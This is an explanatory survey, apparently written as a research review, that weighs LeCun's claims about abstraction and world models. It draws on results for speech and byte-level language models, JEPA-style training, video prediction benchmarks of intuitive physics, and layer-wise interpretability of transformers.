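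This model, which has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, scored 79.3% on words, 71.8% on grammar and 84.5% on story topics. A text model of the same size, trained on the transcripts, scored 83.8%, 71.5% and 89.2%. But on a newer and harder test of grammatical agreement, the speech model scored 69.9% and the text model 85.4%. Higuchi and colleagues also trained a model with 6.5 billion parameters on 6 million hours of conversation. They estimate that speech models with older units need roughly 10,000 times as much data as text models to reach the same average score, while their own speech models need roughly 100 times as much.

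A factor of 100 is still far more than modest extra training, so the evidence supports the premise that writers make the task easier by removing detail. The scoring also makes speech models look slightly better than they are, because it counts only changes from one unit to the next and ignores how long each unit lasts. But progress since 2024 shows that an encoder can remove detail without people doing it first. The encoder learned from sound alone which differences between recordings matter for language, and most of the gain over older models came without any change in the recordings. This gives LeCun's view some support, since the encoder learned its abstractions by the kind of training he recommends. The language model on top of it, however, still predicts discrete units one position at a time, much like a text model.

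### Bytes and learned chunks

In Wang's results, the model trained on single letters scored 7.6 points lower on story endings than the model trained on word pieces from the same text. The model trained on phones grouped into word-sized pieces also scored higher than the single-letter model. The size of the units evidently matters, even when the information about the story stays the same.

Ordinary language models rely on a tokenizer, a program that splits text into word pieces before training and stays fixed afterwards. Byte-level models have no tokenizer and predict text one byte at a time from 256 options, as the Amazon review network did. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) compared several byte-level models with an ordinary token model of 760 million parameters. All the models trained on the same educational web pages, and nearly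 all used about the same computation per byte. One of the byte-level models was H-Net, which the researchers designed to learn how to split text into chunks.

H-Net works in four steps:

1. A small encoder reads the bytes and produces a vector for each.
2. A routing module compares each vector with the one before it and starts a new chunk where they differ enough.
3. A large main network processes one vector per chunk.
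4. A small decoder combines the result with the fine detail from the encoder and predicts the next byte.

The routing module computes the probability of a boundary before byte t as

p = ½(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between transformed versions of the two neighbouring vectors. If the vectors point the same way, cos θ is 1 and p is 0. If they are at right angles, p is 0.5, which is just enough to start a new chunk. Nobody marks the right boundaries for the network. It learns to place them where they help it predict the next byte, with an extra loss term that keeps the average chunk near a chosen length. A yes-or-no decision is hard to improve gradually, so H-Net also blends uncertain chunks with earlier ones, which lets the training procedure adjust the boundaries in small steps.

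| Model | Loss in bits per byte | Average accuracy on seven language tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model on tokens | 0.756 | 53.3 |
| Ordinary model on bytes | 0.859 | 44.1 |
| H-Net with chunks of fixed length | 0.780 | 51.6 |
| H-Net with chunks that end at spaces | 0.755 | 53.4 |
| H-Net with learned chunks | 0.755 | 53.6 |
| H-Net with learned chunks inside learned chunks | 0.743 | 55.5 |

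The ordinary model does badly on bytes largely because they take more compute to process. A token covers 4.6 bytes on average, so a byte model has to run between four and five times as often as a token model to cover the same text. To keep total compute the same, Hwang and colleagues had to reduce the byte model to 210 million parameters. H-Net avoids this problem by running its large network only once per chunk. Its learned chunks average 4.8 bytes, close to the length of a token.

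The version with two levels of chunks matched the average score of a token model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) notes that each level is designed to shorten the sequence by a factor of three, so two levels would give chunks of nine bytes. In practice the chunks averaged seven bytes, somewhat longer than a typical English word.

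The spaces between English words help the network a lot, and splitting text at them works almost as well as one level of learned chunks. H-Net's advantage over a token model was larger in Chinese, which has no spaces. It raised accuracy on a Chinese test of pronoun reference from 59.9% to 66.3%. DNA also has no spaces, and a model with learned chunks needed about 3.6 times less data to match the performance of a model that processes one letter at a time.

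Bytes and speech are both less convenient than tokens, but speech requires far more extra data. A larger H-Net with two levels overtook the token model after 30 billion bytes, early in its training, whereas the best speech model needs about 100 times as much data as a text model. Both bytes and speech make the sequence longer, but speech also adds unpredictable variation in timing and voice. A network can apparently learn to group small units quite easily, but learning which variation to ignore is harder. So the writer's choice of words is an important part of the abstraction that LeCun says people have provided, but the tokenizer isn't.

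### Predicting further ahead

Several methods give a language model a more demanding target than the next token. The simplest is multi-token prediction. After "The glass rolled off the", the network predicts both the next word, "table", and the word after it, without having seen "table". The loss is the sum of the usual losses for each future position. Developers usually drop the extra predictions after training, and the model writes one token at a time.

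Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* why predicting several tokens at once can improve a model's internal representations. When two passages differ in the next token but agree later on, they push the model in the same direction during training, so their representations move closer together. In small models trained on routes through random networks of points, the representations of places with the same future two steps later were more similar than those of random pairs, by 0.21 after multi-token training and 0.03 after ordinary training.

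But multi-token prediction can teach a network false steps. Suppose that every route in the data runs either from A through C to E or from B through D to E. With next-token prediction, a simple model learns that A leads to C. With two-token prediction, it also starts to connect A with D, because C and D both lead to E, even though no route in the data goes from A to D and there may be no road between them. Zhong and colleagues reduce such errors by also training the network to match the representations it will actually have at the later steps.

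Next-latent prediction makes this idea central. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a second, much smaller network alongside the language model. It receives the language model's final internal numbers at the current token, together with the token that actually comes next, and predicts what those numbers will be one token later. In the notation used earlier for a transition model, p(s′ | s, a), the state s is the language model's own summary of the text so far, and the action a is the next token. The training loss has three parts:

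loss = next-token loss + λ₁ × error in the predicted numbers + λ₂ × difference between the next-token probabilities that the predicted and actual numbers give

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two new parts. The language model can generate text without the small network, but the network can make generation up to 3.3 times as fast by drafting several tokens ahead for the language model to check.

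An ordinary language model can look back at any earlier token, so training does little to make it keep a compact summary of the earlier text. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both the next token and its own next state perfectly, its current state must contain everything in the past text that helps predict the rest. They call such a state a belief state.

One of their tests used 91 million random routes through Manhattan, each written as a series of turns. Every model gave a legal next turn 100% of the time. When the researchers forced random detours on the models, 85% of routes remained valid with ordinary training and 95% with next-latent prediction. Multi-token prediction also reached 95%, so predicting internal states was not necessary for that gain. A model with a perfect street map would always continue two routes identically if they led to the same corner and had the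 same destination. The model with next-latent training did so in 71% of cases, and the one with ordinary training in 65%.

### Predicting features of text

LLM-JEPA comes closer to LeCun's own proposal, and LeCun is one of its designers. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, use pairs of texts that describe the same thing in different ways. One member of a pair might be the request "find lines that contain the word glass" and the other the search pattern, in code, that finds them. The model still learns to write the code token by token, but the loss has an additional term:

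loss = next-token loss + λ × distance between the prediction from the request and the representation of the code

To make the prediction, the model reads the request followed by one or more special tokens. Training pushes its internal numbers at the last special token to match those it produces after reading the code. This should push the model to represent what the request and the code have in common. The method requires the model to process each text separately, which triples the compute needed for training.

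Huang and colleagues report that LLM-JEPA did better than ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with several models of one to two billion parameters, on tasks that include search patterns, database queries and school mathematics. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on search patterns, and LLM-JEPA raised its accuracy from 54.4% to 60.6%. The comparison somewhat favoured LLM-JEPA, which got three times as much computation as the ordinary method. The researchers also tried four learning rates for the ordinary method, then kept the best one and tried up to 20 further settings for LLM-JEPA. A more serious limit is that most text doesn't come in the pairs LLM-JEPA needs.

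Two later methods try to improve on LLM-JEPA. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) works with language models that fill in masked text, and makes both versions from a single passage, so it needs no pairs. Its gains in stable settings are modest, such as 1.8 points on school mathematics. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) stores and reuses earlier training pairs, and reports better results than LLM-JEPA on four datasets.

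| Target added to next-token prediction | Task | Ordinary training (%) | With the added target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token | Reaching a target number with given numbers | 33.1 | 57.3 |
| Next-latent | Reaching a target number with given numbers | 33.1 | 58.7 |
| Multi-token | Manhattan routes with detours | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Next-latent | Manhattan routes with detours | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Representation of a paired text (LLM-JEPA) | Writing search patterns, 1 billion parameters | 54.4 | 60.6 |
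| Multi-token | General language tests, 1.3 billion parameters | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| Next-latent | General language tests, 1.3 billion parameters | 58.8 | 59.2 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to LeCun's argument, because they come from models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Teoh and colleagues found that the added targets had almost no benefit there and made next-token prediction slightly worse. We would expect this if text were already abstract enough. The result isn't conclusive, since the researchers think larger models might gain more, and *From Tokens to States* cites a 15% improvement from multi-token prediction on short programming problems.

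The large gains come from tasks in which the right next step depends on a distant goal. In the number puzzle, a model with ordinary training often reaches the last equation with numbers that can't make the target number, and writes a false sum. Digits and arithmetic signs carry no irrelevant detail, so the symbols are already abstract enough. The model has trouble because next-token prediction does too little to train it to plan. Text may therefore leave out enough irrelevant detail, while models trained on it could still benefit from better training targets.

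#### What happens without the token loss

All of these methods keep next-token prediction, or another form of word prediction, as part of the loss. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) removed word prediction to test whether predicting features alone works on text as it does on images. They trained one network to predict the features of masked parts of 100,000 images, and another to predict the features of masked words in 100,000 sentences.

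Their analysis starts from the squared-error loss, which is lowest on average when the network guesses the average of the possible answers. Suppose that a glass either "shattered", with probability two-thirds, or "bounced", with probability one-third, and that the network represents these words as the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best guess is then (0.67, 0.33), which matches neither word. Training can remove the remaining error only by moving the two points together, but then the network no longer distinguishes a broken glass from an intact one. By contrast, a masked patch of an image usually resembles its surroundings, so its possible features lie close together and their average is a reasonable guess.

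The text network did collapse in this way. After it became unstable, its representations of new sentences varied in fewer and fewer directions. Dinh and Vo also trained a version on 3 million sentences and used its features to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It scored 50.0%, which is chance. BERT, a model that learns by predicting masked words, scored 81.9% after training on the same sentences. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the network scored 33.3%, again chance, and BERT scored 59.7%.

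These results show that one simple form of feature prediction fails on text, but not that every form must. Dinh and Vo cite data2vec, a method from 2022 that predicts learned features. Its designers tested it on language as well as images and speech. Dinh and Vo's image network had problems too, since its representations effectively used fewer than five of 1,280 available dimensions.

Still, the averaging problem supports LeCun's claim that a finite vocabulary makes prediction easier. A network that predicts tokens can give "shattered" and "bounced" separate probabilities, whereas a network that outputs a single point has to output something between the two.

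Predicting larger units increases uncertainty. Meta's Large Concept Models treat each sentence as one unit. An encoder turns a sentence into a vector, the model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns that vector back into words. The model can then predict something closer to meaning than exact wording, but most stories have many more plausible next sentences than plausible next words. Their average would be even less informative than the point between "shattered" and "bounced". Huang and colleagues cite the Large Concept Models as earlier work that moved training away from tokens, but don't count them as JEPA because such methods impose a more elaborate structure on the representation space.

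### From tokens to states

*From Tokens to States*, the opinion paper that treats every language model as a formal world model, places these methods on a continuum. It begins with next-token prediction, followed by multi-token prediction and then future-summary prediction, in which the network also predicts a compressed description of the text to come, such as which words will occur in it regardless of order. The paper cites improvements in mathematics and reasoning from future-summary prediction in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Then come next-latent prediction and finally JEPA, which predicts the state that follows an action. On this view, LeCun is wrong to present a choice between two paradigms, since developers can move from one to the other in steps.

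Next-latent prediction is good evidence for this position. It moves part of the target from tokens to internal states while keeping the model's architecture and training text the same. The change was even easier than *From Tokens to States* suggests. According to that paper, predicting continuous states would require special output components, such as those used in diffusion, but Teoh and colleagues used a small, standard network.

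Every successful step toward a JEPA on text has kept token prediction and added another target. When Dinh and Vo replaced token prediction, the network collapsed. If a developer gradually reduced the weight of the token loss to zero, the model might therefore get worse long before it became a JEPA.

The last step also changes the data. *From Tokens to States* estimates that text offers about 10 trillion tokens. A JEPA that predicts the effects of actions needs records of an observation, an action and the next observation, and there are about a billion of these. The paper acknowledges this difference and calls the last step the true break. The word "state" also changes meaning. In next-latent prediction, it is the network's summary of a text, whereas in a JEPA trained on video it comes from camera images.

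## Predicting pixels and predicting learned features of video

LeCun's third premise is that a network learning from video must first learn which details to leave out, and he thinks predicting pixels is a poor way to learn this. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Networks that predict learned features pick up some facts about objects sooner than networks that predict pixels, but they do only slightly better on harder tests. Video generators have also learned a good deal with a method between the two.

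### Filling a gap in a video

V-JEPA, a JEPA for video from LeCun's former group at Meta, learns by filling gaps in short clips. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the version they tested. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts up to three seconds. The network divides it into small blocks, 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and the training procedure hides large regions for the whole length of the clip. A training step then works as follows:

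1. An encoder reads the visible blocks and turns them into lists of numbers, called features.
2. A second network, the target encoder, reads the complete clip and computes features for the hidden blocks.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, guesses the hidden features from the visible ones.
4. The training procedure adjusts the encoder and the predictor so that the guess would have been slightly closer. It leaves the target encoder alone.

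A pixel predictor such as VideoMAEv2 fills the same kind of gap, but it has to produce the hidden pixels themselves. The two losses look similar:

pixel loss = ‖d(f(v)) − h‖²

feature loss = ‖p(f(v)) − f̄(h)‖₁

Here v is the visible part of the clip and h the hidden part. The encoder is f, the target encoder is f̄, the predictor is p, and d is a decoder that outputs pixels. The first loss adds up squared differences between colour values, and the second adds up absolute differences between features.

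The pixels in h are fixed, but the features in f̄(h) change as the encoders learn. No network can predict every thread in a hidden piece of carpet, so the pixel loss always includes some error from the threads. If the target encoder stops representing the threads, the feature loss no longer includes that error.

### How feature prediction can collapse

The same freedom allows a useless solution in which both encoders output the same numbers for every clip. The predictor then only has to repeat those numbers, and the feature loss falls to zero, even though a glass on the table and a glass in pieces on the floor have identical features. Researchers call this collapse, and Dinh and Vo's text network partly collapsed.

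V-JEPA avoids collapse by making the target encoder a slow-moving average of the encoder. After each training step, its internal numbers θ̄ change according to

new θ̄ = α × old θ̄ + (1 − α) × θ

where θ stands for the encoder's internal numbers. The value of α starts at 0.998 and rises to 1, so at first the target encoder moves 0.2% of the way towards the encoder at each step. If the encoder stood still, the target encoder would need about 350 steps to cover half the distance. A constant output would still give the lowest possible loss, but the training procedure can no longer reach it by directly making the targets easier. This works in practice without being a guarantee. Garrido and colleagues end training before the learning rate gets very small, because the encoders would otherwise partly collapse.

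Other designs add a penalty to the loss. VICReg penalises features that hardly vary between examples and features that duplicate one another. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, pushes the features of many examples towards a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud of equal width in every direction. A constant output is a single point with no width, so the penalty rules it out.

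### What a pixel loss rewards first

A network can reconstruct an image well and still have poor features for recognising what is in it. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, give a statistical reason. They split small photographs into patterns and ranked these by how much they vary from one photograph to the next. The patterns that vary most tend to be broad areas of light and dark, and those that vary least tend to be fine edges and textures. They removed some of the patterns from every photograph and trained an ordinary classifier on what remained.

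The classifier reached 45% accuracy using only the top patterns, which account for 90% of the variation in pixel values, and 55% using only the bottom patterns, which account for 20% (the two sets overlap slightly). A squared pixel loss rewards a network for explaining variation, so the network learns the broad patterns first and the patterns that best identify objects last. The loss is also a poor guide to what a network has learned. In one experiment with ten image classes, networks with the same reconstruction error ranged in accuracy from 50% to almost 90%.

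This makes pixel prediction slow and unreliable, but it can still work. Balestriero and LeCun found that the useful features appear if training lasts long enough. They also proved that hiding parts of the image can help, while adding random noise to the pixels doesn't. The conflict nearly disappears for images without backgrounds.

The result doesn't fit easily with LeCun's usual explanation. He blames unpredictable fine detail, such as carpet texture, but in these photographs the fine detail carried more information about the objects than the broad patterns did. An encoder therefore can't discard all fine detail. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing his explanation. In its experiments, predicting features was more robust than predicting the input when the observations contained unpredictable parts.

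### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists test what infants expect of objects by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible event. Garrido and colleagues adapted this test for networks that predict video. They gave the network the first frames of a clip, let it predict the frames that follow, and measured how far the prediction was from what the clip actually showed:

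surprise = ‖p(f(past frames)) − f̄(future frames)‖₁

They repeated this throughout two nearly identical clips and counted the clip with the higher average surprise as the one the network had picked as impossible. Random guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA was not trained for this task.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys (simple simulated scenes), 66% on GRASP (a larger simulated set), and 62% on InfLevel-lab (films of real objects). VideoMAEv2 and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained repeatedly on only 128 hours of video still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys.

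The results vary a lot between properties. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98.1% for support, the expectation that an object falls when nothing holds it up, while untrained networks scored 58.4%. The trained model's prediction error would probably rise if the glass rolled off the table and hung in the air. But it did no better than untrained networks on collisions, or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a network may have to act on objects to learn about them.

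The comparison with VideoMAEv2 doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction target, because the two networks also learned from different videos. The comparison with the language models is even less direct. They can't produce a surprise score for video, so the researchers asked them in words which clip was impossible. Gemini refused to choose 10–15% of the time, and each refusal counted as an error. A low score could mean that the model lacks knowledge of physics or that it processes the video poorly, so it reveals little about what text alone can teach.

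#### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic benchmark, with detailed scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, so a network can't tell whether a clip is impossible from the ball's motion alone.

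*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a successor to V-JEPA trained on over a million hours of internet video. The paper also describes a version that can plan a robot arm's movements after training on a further 62 hours of robot recordings.

| Model | Prediction target | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Cosmos | Compressed features from an autoencoder | 85.4 | 49.4 |
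| V-JEPA | Features learned by feature prediction | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features learned by feature prediction | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | | not reported | 96.4 |

V-JEPA led the pixel predictor by 39 points on the old test but tied with it on the new one. V-JEPA 2 is 3.7 points ahead, but the new test has only about 500 pairs of clips and each score is the best of several runs, so the difference could be chance. The older result shows that feature prediction can teach a network some intuitive physics in simple scenes, but not that the network has learned general rules about objects.

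A network may not even need video to do this well. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used image encoders that had learned only from still pictures. Each frame becomes a point in the encoder's feature space, so a clip becomes a path. They measured how sharply the path turns and how unevenly it moves, and labelled the more irregular clip impossible. Four encoders scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, slightly above V-JEPA 2. (A combination of the four scored 93.3%, a surprisingly large jump for encoders that are each right about 60% of the time, so the individual scores are safer evidence.)

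Internò and colleagues don't claim that these encoders represent physics. Their measures give the same result when a clip is played backwards, so they can't distinguish a glass shattering from shards jumping up to form a glass. If such a simple measure matches V-JEPA 2 on these tests, a modest score is weak evidence of a physical world model.

### What a JEPA provably recovers

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when a JEPA's features are guaranteed to match the real state of the world. Suppose that a list of numbers z describes the true state, such as the position of the glass and the brightness of the lamp, and that the camera turns z into an image in some complicated way. Let h(z) stand for the features that the encoder computes from that image. Klindt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best possible LeJEPA has

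h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The features then contain the whole state, and a weighted sum of them gives any part of it.

The proof assumes that the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and that each changes a little at random from one observation to the next, with a correlation of ρ between neighbouring values. LeJEPA trains the encoder to make the features of neighbouring observations as similar as possible. A feature that is a linear function of the hidden variables keeps the correlation ρ, but a quadratic part of a feature has a correlation of only ρ², and a cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these fall to 0.81 and about 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes neighbouring features less similar, so the best encoder's features are linear functions of the hidden variables.

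Within the class of worlds they study, Klindt and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are Gaussian. Many physical variables aren't, such as the height of a glass that is either on the table or on the floor, which has two common values with little between them. In a test with images of a simulated two-jointed arm, the true joint angles explained 95% of the variation in the features when the researchers drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution. When the images came from a controller moving the arm towards goals, the angles never explained more than 50%.

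*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to variables that lie on curved surfaces, such as the direction from which a camera views an object. *DSReg* (2026) addresses the problem that the rotation Q can mix variables. For example, one feature might combine 0.6 of the glass's position with 0.8 of the lamp's brightness, and a JEPA's usual loss does nothing to separate them. Even if the network recovers the variables perfectly, it is a world model only in the weaker sense, because it must still learn how actions change the state, as Klindt and colleagues note.

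Current models can also keep details that they should ignore. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel, a JEPA that takes actions into account, on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. It succeeded in 50.8% of attempts with the usual appearance, 6% after the background colour changed, and 12% after the block's shape changed. The background colour doesn't affect how the block moves, so a good abstraction would leave it out. But a background that never changes is perfectly predictable, and a loss that rewards predictable features doesn't train the network to drop it. This supports Levine's view that a network needs a goal to determine which details matter.

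### What video generators learn

Veo 3, a video generator that Google DeepMind released in 2025, depicts events better than we would expect if predicting images had taught it about textures but little about how objects behave. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it a starting image and an instruction, and checked whether the video it produced solved the task. They generated 18,384 videos for 62 tasks judged by eye and seven scored systematically. The model had been specifically trained for almost none of these tasks.

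Veo 3's videos showed some objects floating and others sinking, and air resistance slowing falling objects. The model also removed objects from a pile in an order that kept the rest standing, and moved a red dot through mazes without crossing walls. On 5×5 mazes, it found a valid path within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released by Google about three months earlier. But it did worse than chance on visual puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, and it failed to plan how to get a sofa through a small door.

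A language model may account for some of Veo 3's successes, because it rewrites the user's instructions before the video generator receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that this explains the success at sudoku. For mazes, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably find the path from the image alone, so the video generator probably did find it. The physical examples are weaker evidence, because the researchers counted even one success in twelve attempts as a sign of ability, and the generator may not be able to distinguish its correct videos from its incorrect ones.

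Interactive generators also respond to actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it, and can keep the scene consistent for a few minutes. It is formally a transition model because it predicts the next image from earlier images and an action. But walking through a scene mostly tests whether the model keeps track of where things are, and much less whether it can predict what happens when they break, spill or collide.

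#### Do generators prefer possible events?

Generators score much lower on tests that compare pairs of videos. *LikePhys* (2025) pairs simulated videos of events such as a swinging pendulum or a falling ball, with one physical error in one video of each pair, and checks which video a generator assigns a higher likelihood. Internò and colleagues list average scores of 39% to 56% for twelve generators, where guessing would give 50%. Scores vary widely between events. One version of the generator Wan scored 87% on pendulums and 37% on draped cloth, and several others scored below 25% on waving flags. A generator that had learned nothing about flags should score about 50%, so these low scores suggest that something else, perhaps how easy the motion is to draw, affects the likelihoods. The test may therefore miss physical knowledge that a generator has.

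Another experiment suggests that generators can produce more physically accurate videos than they usually do. Internò and colleagues used a generator called MAGI-1 to continue real films of physical events, and scored how well the movement matched what really happened. The continuations scored 50.0 on average. Choosing the one with the lowest V-JEPA 2 prediction error out of 16 raised the score to 62.3, and always choosing the best one would have raised it to 72.9. So the generator often produced a continuation that was better than its average, and V-JEPA 2's features could help to find it. The still-image encoders did slightly better at this too, with 64.5.

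#### Most generators don't predict raw pixels

Veo 3 and similar systems are weaker counterexamples to LeCun's argument than they seem, because most modern generators predict compressed representations rather than pixels. An autoencoder first learns to compress each image or short clip into a smaller set of numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. The generator predicts these numbers, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them back into pixels.

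Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia, works on such compressed features. On the original IntPhys it scored 85.4%, far above the pixel predictor's 59.4% and close to V-JEPA 2's 87.2%. The models differ in other ways, and Cosmos scored at chance on IntPhys 2, but the result suggests that predicting compressed features instead of raw pixels helps a lot, even if the features come from reconstruction. LeCun is probably right that a network learns more easily from video once something has compressed it, but the evidence doesn't show that only a JEPA can do the compressing.

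Generated video is easier to check, because people can watch it and notice when a glass passes through a table, while a JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers. But *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning one robot action takes about 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2's features and about four minutes with generated video.

### Training on text and video together

Most multimodal models start from a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from images. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch on text and visual data in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study by Meta and New York University that LeCun helped supervise. Their models predict text one token at a time and use diffusion to produce images and video frames.

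Tong and colleagues compared raw pixels, compressed features from autoencoders, and features from encoders built to recognise what an image shows. The recognition features worked best for answering questions about images and for generating them. Raw pixels gave worse images, but the gap in answering questions was fairly small, and the researchers think pixels may become competitive with more computing power. The best encoder, SigLIP 2, had also learned from image captions, so some of its abstraction came from people's words. Its success therefore isn't clear evidence that a network can find the right abstractions from vision alone.

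Adding video to the training data barely changed how well the models predicted text. A model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of video predicted new web pages slightly better than a model trained on the same text alone, and predicted a less familiar collection of notes slightly worse. This might be because text already contains the physical knowledge that writers constantly rely on. But a model could also learn a lot of physics from video without much change in its average loss on text, because most sentences on the web don't depend on how a glass falls.

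Adding text had a clearer benefit. With the amount of visual data fixed, it improved image generation, probably in part because the model understood the instructions better. Tong and colleagues also trained models to predict what a moving robot's camera would see next, given four earlier frames and a movement written as text. They used the predictions to plan routes. A model trained on 50 billion tokens each of robot data and general video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of robot data alone. In a separate test with 200 billion tokens in total, about 1% robot data was enough for the model to perform competitively.

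Training on ordinary text also improved the robot predictions, though less than training on video did. The model may have learned something about space from text that helped it predict the view after a turn. But it received every movement as a string of numbers, so training on text may only have made it better at reading the commands.

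## The abstractions that language models form in their layers

LeCun told Fridman that text allows a network to succeed "without lifting the abstraction level and by directly predicting words". This could mean only that developers don't have to set up separate training for abstraction, as they do with a JEPA. It could also mean that the network never forms abstractions beyond the words it receives. Researchers can test the second reading by examining the numbers the network computes between reading the text and predicting the next token.

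Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama-3 has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Each layer copies information from earlier tokens (a process called attention), then processes the numbers at each token separately. Suppose a model has read "The glass rolled off the table and". The numbers at the last token initially encode little more than the word "and", but after the last layer the model must be able to use them to give "shattered" a high probability and "floated" a low one. To make that possible, the layers have to combine the relevant information about the glass, the table and the fall.

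Roughly, early layers join word pieces into words and phrases, middle layers represent meaning in a form that different languages share, and late layers turn that meaning back into particular tokens. These stages overlap, and their boundaries vary between models.

### From word pieces to sentences

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces that mean little on their own, so the model has to reassemble it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, each ideally responding to one recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced each other and tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model. When Haiku read a French request for the opposite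 of "petit", the several tokens of "contraire" together activated features that also respond to other languages. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples of what the model can do don't show how often it does it.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the change from layer to layer more systematically. They ran 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a general text collection through five open models with 32 layers each. At every layer, they recorded the numbers each model computed for the last token and estimated their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the passages differ inside the network.

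The estimate relies on distances between neighbouring points. If points lie evenly on a surface with d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^d. To find twice as many neighbours, you have to go further by a factor of about

r₂ₖ / rₖ ≈ 2^(1/d)

where rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. On a line, the factor is 2. In ten dimensions, it is only about 1.07. Although each model uses 4,096 numbers per token, Cheng and colleagues found intrinsic dimensions in the tens. In four of the models, the dimension began to rise sharply at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak came between layers 17 and 23.

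To find out what the models represented at the peak, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer. The classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length and whether it contained a given word. They became better at detecting swapped words, words that made no sense in context, and clauses in an implausible order. On these tasks, they reached or approached their best scores within the peak. The network was therefore losing surface detail and gaining information about grammar and meaning, even as the number of dimensions rose. A good abstraction of a sentence may need many dimensions because sentences can differ in meaning in many ways.

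Some of this change is unavoidable, because the last token starts with almost no information about the rest of the passage. But when the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low throughout, even though the model could still copy information from earlier tokens. An untrained network showed no peak either. Both results suggest that the peak comes from something the network learned about coherent text. Models in which the peak began earlier also tended to predict text better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average loss was 0.65, based on only 15 combinations of model and text collection.

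### A representation that languages share

LeCun told Fridman that when he plans an answer about a mathematical concept, his thinking doesn't depend on whether he will express it in French, Russian or English. This independence from language is a useful criterion for abstract thought. LeCun said language models don't plan answers this way. But if a model represents a sentence and its translation in much the same way, it has at least part of what he thought it lacked.

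In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared 5,260 English sentences with their professional Chinese translations. In the middle layers of four models, the numbers representing a sentence were much closer to those for its translation than to those for an unrelated sentence. The models included Llama-3, trained mostly on English, and Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese.

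The researchers then used a method called the logit lens to see which tokens an intermediate layer is closest to. A model normally calculates its next-token probabilities from its last layer. The logit lens applies the same calculation earlier:

p = softmax(O h)

The matrix that a language model normally uses to score every token can also be applied to the numbers at an intermediate layer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and used this method to compare, at each layer, the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither was above chance. From layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was clearly more probable, even though both the input and the correct output were Chinese.

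The shared representation seems to lie closest to whichever language dominated the training data, which isn't always English, but it doesn't seem to be a sentence in that language. When Baichuan-2 read English, Chinese tokens led in its middle layers. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had no clear leading language there, yet it still represented translations similarly.

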